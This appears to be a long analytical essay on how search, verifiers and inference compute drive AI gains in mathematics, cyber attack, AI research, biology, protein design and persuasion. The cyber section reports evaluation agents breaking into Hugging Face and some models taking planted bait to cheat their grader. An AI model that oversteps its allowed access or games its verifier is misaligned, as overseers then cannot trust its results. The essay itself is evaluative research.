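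One checks such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree 3 in three variables have 60 coefficients in total, so even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, such maps, and there are far more at higher degrees. Even a perfect, instant verifier doesn't make a search of that size possible. The model had to generate candidates that were much better than random ones, an ability that came from its training.

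Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the seeds hid a backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour where the seeds came from. An ordinary random number generator, started from the clock, had produced them. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

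Searchers had been trying phrases because an NSA employee remembered the seeds as coming from a joke phrase, but no amount of computing would have made that succeed. The right idea needed very little computing: if the clock counted whole seconds, for instance, ten years would contain about 315 million possible starting values, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation has practically no chance of reproducing one.

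Search could find the origin of the seeds, even though it is a historical fact, because the published seeds contained enough information to confirm the answer. Half an hour is also a very different scale from 10,000 agents working for days, so a problem's fame and the years it has gone unanswered are poor guides to how much computing it will take.

### What a single success can show

A case report shows that a system reached a certain level, and sometimes how much it cost. For Navier–Stokes, both are now roughly known. This evidence is useful because competition problems are nearly exhausted as a test and provide little information about research at this level.

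The successful problem used about $6.5 million of tokens at public rates, but OpenAI spent $15 million at the same rates without knowing in advance which problem would be solved. The smaller figure therefore understates the cost of a similar effort, which would probably include failed attempts as well.

Failures also affect how impressive a success is. Suppose one company has a 90% chance of solving a famous problem and tries only that one. Another has a 5% chance on each of 40 problems and tries them all, which gives it an 87% chance of solving at least one. If both companies announce only their successes, outsiders are about equally likely to hear of a success from either, although the first has a far more capable system.

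Companies sometimes report failures. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it produced a lesser result about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. This failure became public because the by-product was worth announcing. An attempt that produced nothing would probably have stayed private.

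A single success also doesn't show how results improve with more compute. Hubert and colleagues could plot AlphaProof's returns because they ran it on the same problems with very different budgets. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes only once, so we can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or whether 100,000 would have solved another Millennium problem in the same week. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000, but these are different problems, and the group working on Navier–Stokes started with the Euler solution.

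Dividing the credit between better models, expert guidance and more inference compute is just as hard. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded in November. In between, Alpöge took charge of the direction and new partial results appeared. The model may also have improved, and the budget may have changed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, thinks Alpöge has perhaps been more adept than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. He doesn't know how much of this reflects skill and how much reflects "access to better models and more compute", but assumes that both matter.

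An experiment could separate the effects of the model, the expert and the amount of compute by running an older and a newer model, with and without the expert, at low and high compute. That takes eight runs per problem, and all of them would have to finish before anyone published a solution, because later models could learn it.

### From Riemann to anything testable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a much broader conclusion. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This would include building better AI, since companies can test whether one AI system is better than another. He compared the result to a private company enriching a large amount of uranium to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same process may be able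 to reach that level.

Yudkowsky also responded to the concern, raised by earlier results, that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades before the proof. Just a week before it, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz cautions that some of them rarely update their forecasts.

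This answers the suspicion that someone chose the problem after seeing which one was solved. It doesn't show how many comparable problems the same effort would solve. The Millennium problems are also a fixed list, and OpenAI's agents tried all six open ones in September and solved one.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that progress in mathematics will soon carry over to AI research but disputes that this makes disaster more likely. Snider argues that Claude became a superhuman mathematician before it could act broadly in the world, and that it worked on the problem for weeks without cheating or giving up. Snider hopes that such a system could do safety research. A commenter replied that this helps only if safety is the same kind of problem, with a solution to find.

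That claim depends on how much time and compute a test takes. Lean can check each step of a proof quickly and reliably. Testing whether a new training method improves a large model requires training the model, which can take weeks on thousands of chips, and results from small trial models don't always hold for large ones. If a test takes a week, one set of machines can run only 52 tests a year, however many ideas the agents produce. It is also easier to raise a benchmark score by accident or by cheating than to fake a Lean proof.

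Yudkowsky's inference is therefore most convincing for the parts of AI research where tests are quick and hard to cheat, such as making a training program run faster without changing its output. The elliptic-curve seeds give the inference some support outside pure mathematics, since Claude found an answer that people had missed for years and that a computer could confirm almost at once.

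## Tests of cyber attack and AI research skills

A computer can often check within seconds whether a cyber attack works, as it can with a Lean proof. Much of AI research also produces a numerical result, such as a program's speed or a trained model's score. Among the skills that could do serious harm, these two come closest to having the fast, automatic checks that made search work in chess.

Cyber attack meets the other three conditions unevenly. Anyone can install public software and experiment on it in private, so a model can practise using only machine time. A company network is harder to copy, because someone must first build it and fill it with realistic machines and accounts. Tests on real software show that there is still room for improvement, and the capture-the-flag curves were still rising when the token budgets ran out. Longer operations need a different test, so AISI has built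 several simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

### Two simulated company networks

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

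*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos versions is weak evidence by itself that the newer one is better. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time.

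AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be harder. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, oldest first.

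| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

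AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. If GPT-6 Astra didn't have the same head start, the error accounts for part of the difference in time and cost.

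### Newer models or larger budgets

On Zero Energy, the progress came from newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% as much money as GPT-6 Astra. Two other sets of tests also showed gains from newer models. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra turned recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models.

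Constantin gives budgets for Zero Energy in dollars, which can be converted to tokens only roughly. Willison's calculation for the Navier–Stokes run implies a public price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, $429 pays for fewer than 9 million output tokens. Agents usually read much more than they write, at a lower price, so the total was probably higher and can't be compared directly with the 100 million tokens allowed on The Last Ones.

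Even a capable model still needed enough inference compute to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a test that stopped after five hours would have recorded twelve failures. No model in AISI's earlier experiments finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. But there is no sign that any affordable amount of inference compute would have let GPT-5.6 Sol solve Zero Energy.

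The published results don't show why the newer model did better. OpenAI may have used more reinforcement learning, better practice environments, more human data about security, or all of these. If most of the gain came from practice against a verifier, then cyber attack skill is like chess and theorem proving in that it grows mainly with training compute.

### What live targets add

Irregular's tests are closer to real conditions because they use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by predicted difficulty.

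| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very good, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, though the elite challenges do seem to be an exception. Irregular also observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Experts led OpenAI's assessments and may have chosen targets or directed effort in ways that Irregular's tests did not. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened".

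Most of these tests leave out an opponent. In chess, a program can try a million continuations in its head before it moves, and nothing happens to it if most of them are bad. On a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of getting the attacker noticed and shut out, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. Then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + d)

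If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), an attacker who is never detected will eventually succeed. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of being detected and ending the attack (d), the chance of eventual success falls to 50%. At d = 5%, it is 17%. More attempts can't raise this ceiling, just as they can't raise the one set by a verifier that accepts wrong answers. More thinking can help only by making each attempt more likely to succeed or harder to detect.

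Evading detection was the only skill on which GPT-6 Astra barely improved over GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's smaller, self-contained tasks, scoring 52% against 51%. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. Evasion may have improved less because an attacker gets a clear signal when something works but often none when a defender has noticed, which makes successful evasion hard to verify. Developers may also have trained the models less on it.

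Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated AI defender, which changed the network's settings during the attack, cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. Alias Robotics sells security products and has an interest in this result, but the wide range suggests that how a network is configured matters a great deal.

Attackers have two advantages. An attacker who can get the target's software can rehearse on a private copy, where nobody is watching and d is zero. Systems built for one organisation are harder to rehearse on, because outsiders don't know how they work. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they breach can also try many. With a 17% chance of success at each of ten independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 84%.

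The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network. It scored them from network traffic and machine logs and ignored the models' own accounts of what they had done, according to its report, *The Offensive Frontier*. Only Claude Mythos finished, but cheap software wrapped around the models then closed the gap between it and the others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A model's failure under one setup is therefore weak evidence about what it can do under another. The same is true in formal proofs, where a different program nearly quadrupled one model's results.

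There has also been at least one real breach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach exposed a problem with the verifier, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may break into the one that marks its work. OpenAI later gave models some of the hardest tasks from that evaluation and left bait that would let them cheat this way. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could in principle defeat a Lean kernel too, but cyber attack is the only skill here where getting better at the task directly makes a model better at defeating the test.

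### The Kimi K3 assessment and the removal of cyberattack data

The tests described so far involve closed models from American companies. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack.

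ExploitBench therefore doesn't test finding the flaw, which is often the hard part. A high score may also reflect what a model has read about these particular flaws rather than how well it reasons about software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers were in the training data and built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

Moonshot came closer to separating those two explanations when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

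The removal erased 9.5 points of the 57.5-point improvement over the predecessor, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Differences are also compressed near the top of a scale, so a harder test might have shown a larger loss.

The result is good evidence that a model doesn't need a large specialised collection of attack material to become a capable attacker. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still learn how programs, operating systems and networks work, and how to write and debug code, from the rest of its training data. Attacks mostly use this same knowledge. Defenders and ordinary programmers need it too, so few people would want a model trained without any of it.

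It is much weaker evidence that compute replaced the missing data. Outsiders don't know how much material Moonshot removed, how much its filter missed, or whether the model still practised on security tasks during reinforcement learning. Even a small remaining share could matter a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, 1% of the original training data was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

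A proper test would train several models with different amounts of attack material removed, then give each one increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and inference compute. If the gaps between the models closed as compute rose, compute would be replacing the data, but if they stayed the same, the removed material would contain something that practice doesn't supply. Moonshot's two scores are one point on each of two curves of score against compute.

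Related work suggests that models can learn a good deal from practice. Induction Labs trained a model on experience that the model gathered by exploring on its own. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of command-line tasks kept out of its training. Attackers use command lines constantly, but these tasks were not attacks. A language model has also already learned from human writing about computers before it starts exploring.

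### Task length and judgement in AI research

AI research tasks vary more than cyber attack tasks in how well they meet the four conditions. Speeding up a program has a nearly perfect verifier, because a computer can time the new version and check that its output matches the old one's. Testing a new training method takes longer, and a question such as which research direction to pursue may have no answer for years. There is plenty of headroom, as nobody knows how efficient training could become.

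METR measures progress with the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the start of 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. Because the tasks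 have changed, the 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

These results compare successive models, which differ in training data, training compute and how long they reason. A rising horizon shows that the skill is improving quickly, but not how much of the improvement an older model could have achieved with more inference compute.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with skilled people. The models usually matched or beat them on coding tasks and on optimisation tasks, which involve improving a measurable result and so produce a score for every attempt. The models did worse where the result was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models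 were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

One would expect this pattern if verifiers drive progress, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar one. The three measures on which it detected faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy to automate and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on the hard-to-score tasks that require judgement, so either some of the skill carries over from checkable work or developers have found ways to train judgement too.

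### Larger budgets on FrontierML

Induction Labs' benchmark FrontierML tests models on machine learning work with different resource budgets. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher with larger budgets. This evidence on AI research is more like the experiments on proofs than METR's trend is, because it compares each model with itself at different budgets.

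The budgets covered both compute and data, so the result is limited evidence of how far one can replace the other. If a model trains a better network with ten times the chips and ten times the examples, the improvement may come from either. Some models did not benefit from larger budgets. A model may need to be good enough at planning experiments before more resources help it, just as the smallest models in Song and colleagues' tests gained nothing from checking their own answers.

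Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark of the same name, which it credits to a company called Synthetic Sciences. Agents get 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 chips for each of 25 research problems, and they have to devise their own experiments and decide how to measure success. All five models tested fell below the target. Because the benchmark used only one time limit, the results don't show whether more time would have helped, but the agents lacked the ready-made verifier that optimisation tasks provide.

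Outside tests may also give AI agents far less compute than AI companies do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference at something like 10,000-fold but gave no source. If this figure is even roughly right and scores keep rising with compute, public benchmarks understate what the companies' own research agents can do.

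### How tightly experiments limit AI research

An AI system can think of a new training method in minutes, but finding out whether it works means training something. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, and if AI makes it infinitely fast, the project still takes 50. In general, if experiments take up a share e of the time and AI speeds up everything else by a factor s,

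overall speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

which can never exceed 1/e. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With e at 80%, research could become at most 25% faster, however many agents a company ran.

The case that computing power tightly limits AI research is strongest for methods that matter only at large scale. Small trial models are a poor guide to how well these methods work, and the final test needs a company's best machines, which are also needed for other work. Poor judgement makes the problem worse, because a company with more ideas than it can test has to pick the good ones.

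The argument for a loose limit is that e isn't fixed. A training program that runs twice as fast allows twice as many experiments on the same chips, and models already match skilled people at this kind of speedup task. Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early or learn more from small ones. In Jones's work on Hex, results from small boards predicted those on larger boards well. Better reasoning also improves the choice of experiments. If one idea in 100 works and a team can test 50, it has a 39% chance of finding one that does. If careful reasoning narrows the list until one in 20 works, the same 50 tests give it a 92% chance. The disagreement is largely about how well people or models can predict an experiment's result without running it.

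The best available evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that AI research could be largely automated within about a year.

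Those figures put a rough bound on e. If progress has doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone has sped up research by a factor of more than 1.5. By Amdahl's law, experiments and anything else AI can't accelerate must then have taken up less than two thirds of the time. This rules out the most pessimistic values, but the limit could still be just above the present pace or far beyond it. The estimate also treats benchmark progress as a measure of research speed, which is only approximately right.

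Outsiders can't examine the evidence that would narrow this down. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about it.

Even under a tight limit, AI research would differ from laboratory science in what its experiments require. An experiment on a protein needs materials, instruments and time for the chemistry to happen, whereas an experiment on a training method consists almost entirely of computing. A company can buy more chips to run more experiments in parallel, though it can't make a single long training run finish immediately.

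## Trials in biology, persuasion and forecasting

Experiments in AI research need little besides computers. Most other work gets its feedback from people, materials or events, and several writers argue that, for this reason, more search and inference compute will never improve AI at that work the way it did at chess.

### The case that real work is unlike chess

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay in Understanding AI. Chess has simple, fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so more computing power can always make a chess program stronger. For tasks such as inventing a technology or running an organisation, Lee thinks knowledge matters at least as much, and much of it is in private databases and people's heads. A student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't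 become superhuman by reading another 180. Going further takes experiments, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, turns this into an argument about automated AI research. Writing about most jobs describes the work without recording anyone doing it. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the product itself. For other jobs, Reed compares training a model on text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A data centre full of automated researchers would then raise its benchmark scores without getting much better at the work those benchmarks stand for. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

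A chess program can also try a move, see what follows and return to the same position. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that nobody can reset the real world this way. They add that if any step of a plan may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward to learn from shrinks exponentially with the plan's length, as it does for a long argument checked only at the end.

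Chance is another obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the resampling study with Stroebl, argue that few real tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess does, and that in many tasks people already come close to the limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can test both predictions.

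Barak and Edelman use Swedish army entrance tests to argue that processing information quickly is not the key to long-range strategy. Men who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2. If speed were the key, they argue, companies would pick their leaders from the very top of the scale. But the data cover only the narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

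### Ways to need fewer real trials

The best reply is that feedback is necessary but computing can replace most of it. A simulator can stand in for the world, as it does in weather forecasting. A verifier trained on the results of past trials can predict the result of a new one. General reasoning can also pick trials that are more likely to work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee criticises in the essay, gave Lee an example. If the behaviour of a molecular structure depends on quantities that nobody has measured, a clever designer can look for another structure that works whatever those quantities are, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them.

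Reed answers several versions of this reply. A simulated market would need to contain its buyers' preferences, which nobody knows until they buy something. Learning more from each example doesn't help with tasks that have no examples. An AI that learns on the job would avoid both problems, but its designers would need varied real problems to find out which learning method works best. Automatic checks also miss things that people care about. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

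Reed is right about tasks with no data at all, but few tasks are that extreme. If good reasoning had cut Edison's list from 1,600 materials to 40, he would still have had to test those 40, but the testing would have taken a fortieth of the time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many real trials computing can save, which may differ greatly from one skill to another.

### Novices in a real laboratory

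Language models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

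The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type common in gene therapy. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as time allowed. They all had training in safety and in using language models, but none in the laboratory work itself. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

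Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding and 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the model group completed the step in 21 of them.

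This null result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence against a moderate one.

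It also gives a hint about inference compute, because participants chose how much to use the models. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells. However, struggling participants may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use. Even the heaviest user consumed less than a seventieth of the tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt at The Last Ones.

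More tokens would not have fixed some of the problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice. If so, the novices lacked a verifier, as the models did on HealthBench.

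The trial is also old for this field. It started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. A year later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks. Such a model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. It is unclear how much that would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory, because the trial's participants got less help than high benchmark scores in 2025 had suggested.

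### Proteins that bind their targets

Protein-design trials test only the computational work, because professionals do the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes a task to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein. GPT-6.2 worked out three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, explains that specialised biology models then filled in the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. A partner company made 322 of the designs, and 35 bound to their targets.

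Anthropic had published a larger test in August. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models about 16,000 words of instructions, a budget for cloud computing and a list of targets. The models researched the targets, installed and ran open-source design programs, and chose 30 designs per target, with no human input into the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. One target, RBX1, had recently been used in an open design competition, so the models' results can be compared with those of other designers.

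| Designs | Tested | Bound | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Claude, 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| Open competition, RBX1 only | 245 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Claude, RBX1 only | 90 | 28 | 31% |

The first two rows don't fairly compare the companies, because the targets differed and some are much harder than others. More than half of GPT-6.2's successes were against one target, and only one design bound the hardest target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares OpenAI's 10.9% success rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The same caution applies to that comparison.

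Claude got its results by operating specialised models, which learned from protein data that laboratories had collected. General reasoning is a poor substitute for that training on at least one task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, as AlphaFold 2 does. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on this task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

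### What a slow verifier does to search

When each test is slow and costly, designers do better to spend extra computing on choosing good attempts than on making more of them. The coverage formula shows how much this can save. If a share h of the designs sent to a laboratory will bind, and the designs are independent, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder is

m = log 0.05 / log(1 − h)

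| Share of designs that bind | Laboratory tests for a 95% chance of a binder |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10.9% | 26 |
| 27% | 10 |
| 49% | 5 |

According to Shanehsazzadeh, early design campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 proteins to find binders, while recent methods need tens to hundreds. Better design programs account for part of this drop, as do learned verifiers, which predict how a design and its target will fit together and filter out unpromising designs before anyone makes them. Verifiers also help rank the rest. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all its designs. In the best cases, computing has removed the need for more than 99% of laboratory tests, which strongly supports the view that it can replace feedback.

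The same table shows why the gains shrink as the success rate rises. Going from one binder in 10,000 designs to one in ten saves nearly 30,000 tests, but once 27% of designs bind, even a perfect verifier could save at most nine more. Hard targets leave more room for improvement. If each of OpenAI's five targets got about 64 designs, the hardest had a success rate of 1.6%, and it would take about 190 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a binder.

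A learned verifier also makes mistakes, and a larger search gives it more chances to make them. Shanehsazzadeh checked the three combined predictors on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 were known to bind. They scored 0.66 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.11. Improving the predictors requires more laboratory results.

One comparison comes close to measuring how much extra computing improves results. Claude Mythos Preview produced designs for 14 targets at once with $50,000 of cloud computing, about $3,600 per target, and 26.7% of the designs bound their targets. When it worked on one target at a time with $10,000 for each, 35.1% did. The larger budget may explain the increase, but the targets were slightly different, and working on one at a time may also have helped. With only two budgets tested, it is unclear where the gains would stop.

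Binding is also only the first test a medicine has to pass. As Faisal notes, OpenAI published no data on whether its proteins have a useful effect or are toxic. Answering those questions requires experiments on cells, then animals, then patients, each slower and more expensive than a binding test. Scores on computer benchmarks can't replace these experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* calls such benchmarks for protein models "often of limited value", since it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

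### Changing people's minds

Persuasive messages are also slow to verify, because the only real test is whether they change what people think. Bostrom listed social manipulation among the powers of a superintelligent system. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and point out that being more intelligent than a dog is little help in talking it out of a bone. Large experiments from 2025 provide better evidence than this analogy.

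*Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about ten American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic, which even fairly small models can manage.

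The same two researchers and others then studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They could separate several possible sources of persuasive power:

- **Model size.** Ten times the training compute went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion on a 100-point scale of agreement. At that rate, another five points would take more than 1,000 times the compute.
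- **Further training.** Training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o, which probably differed mainly in such later training by OpenAI, were about 3.5 points apart, more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to give.
- **Instructions.** The right prompt raised the effect by up to 27%. The most successful one told the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence.
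- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point on average.

The most effective further training was a form of search. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations with people to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one to send. This is best-of-n with a learned verifier, so persuasion does improve with inference compute once such a verifier exists, though building this one required a large set of human conversations.

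The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, as one would expect from a search that rewards changing people's opinions regardless of whether the claims are true.

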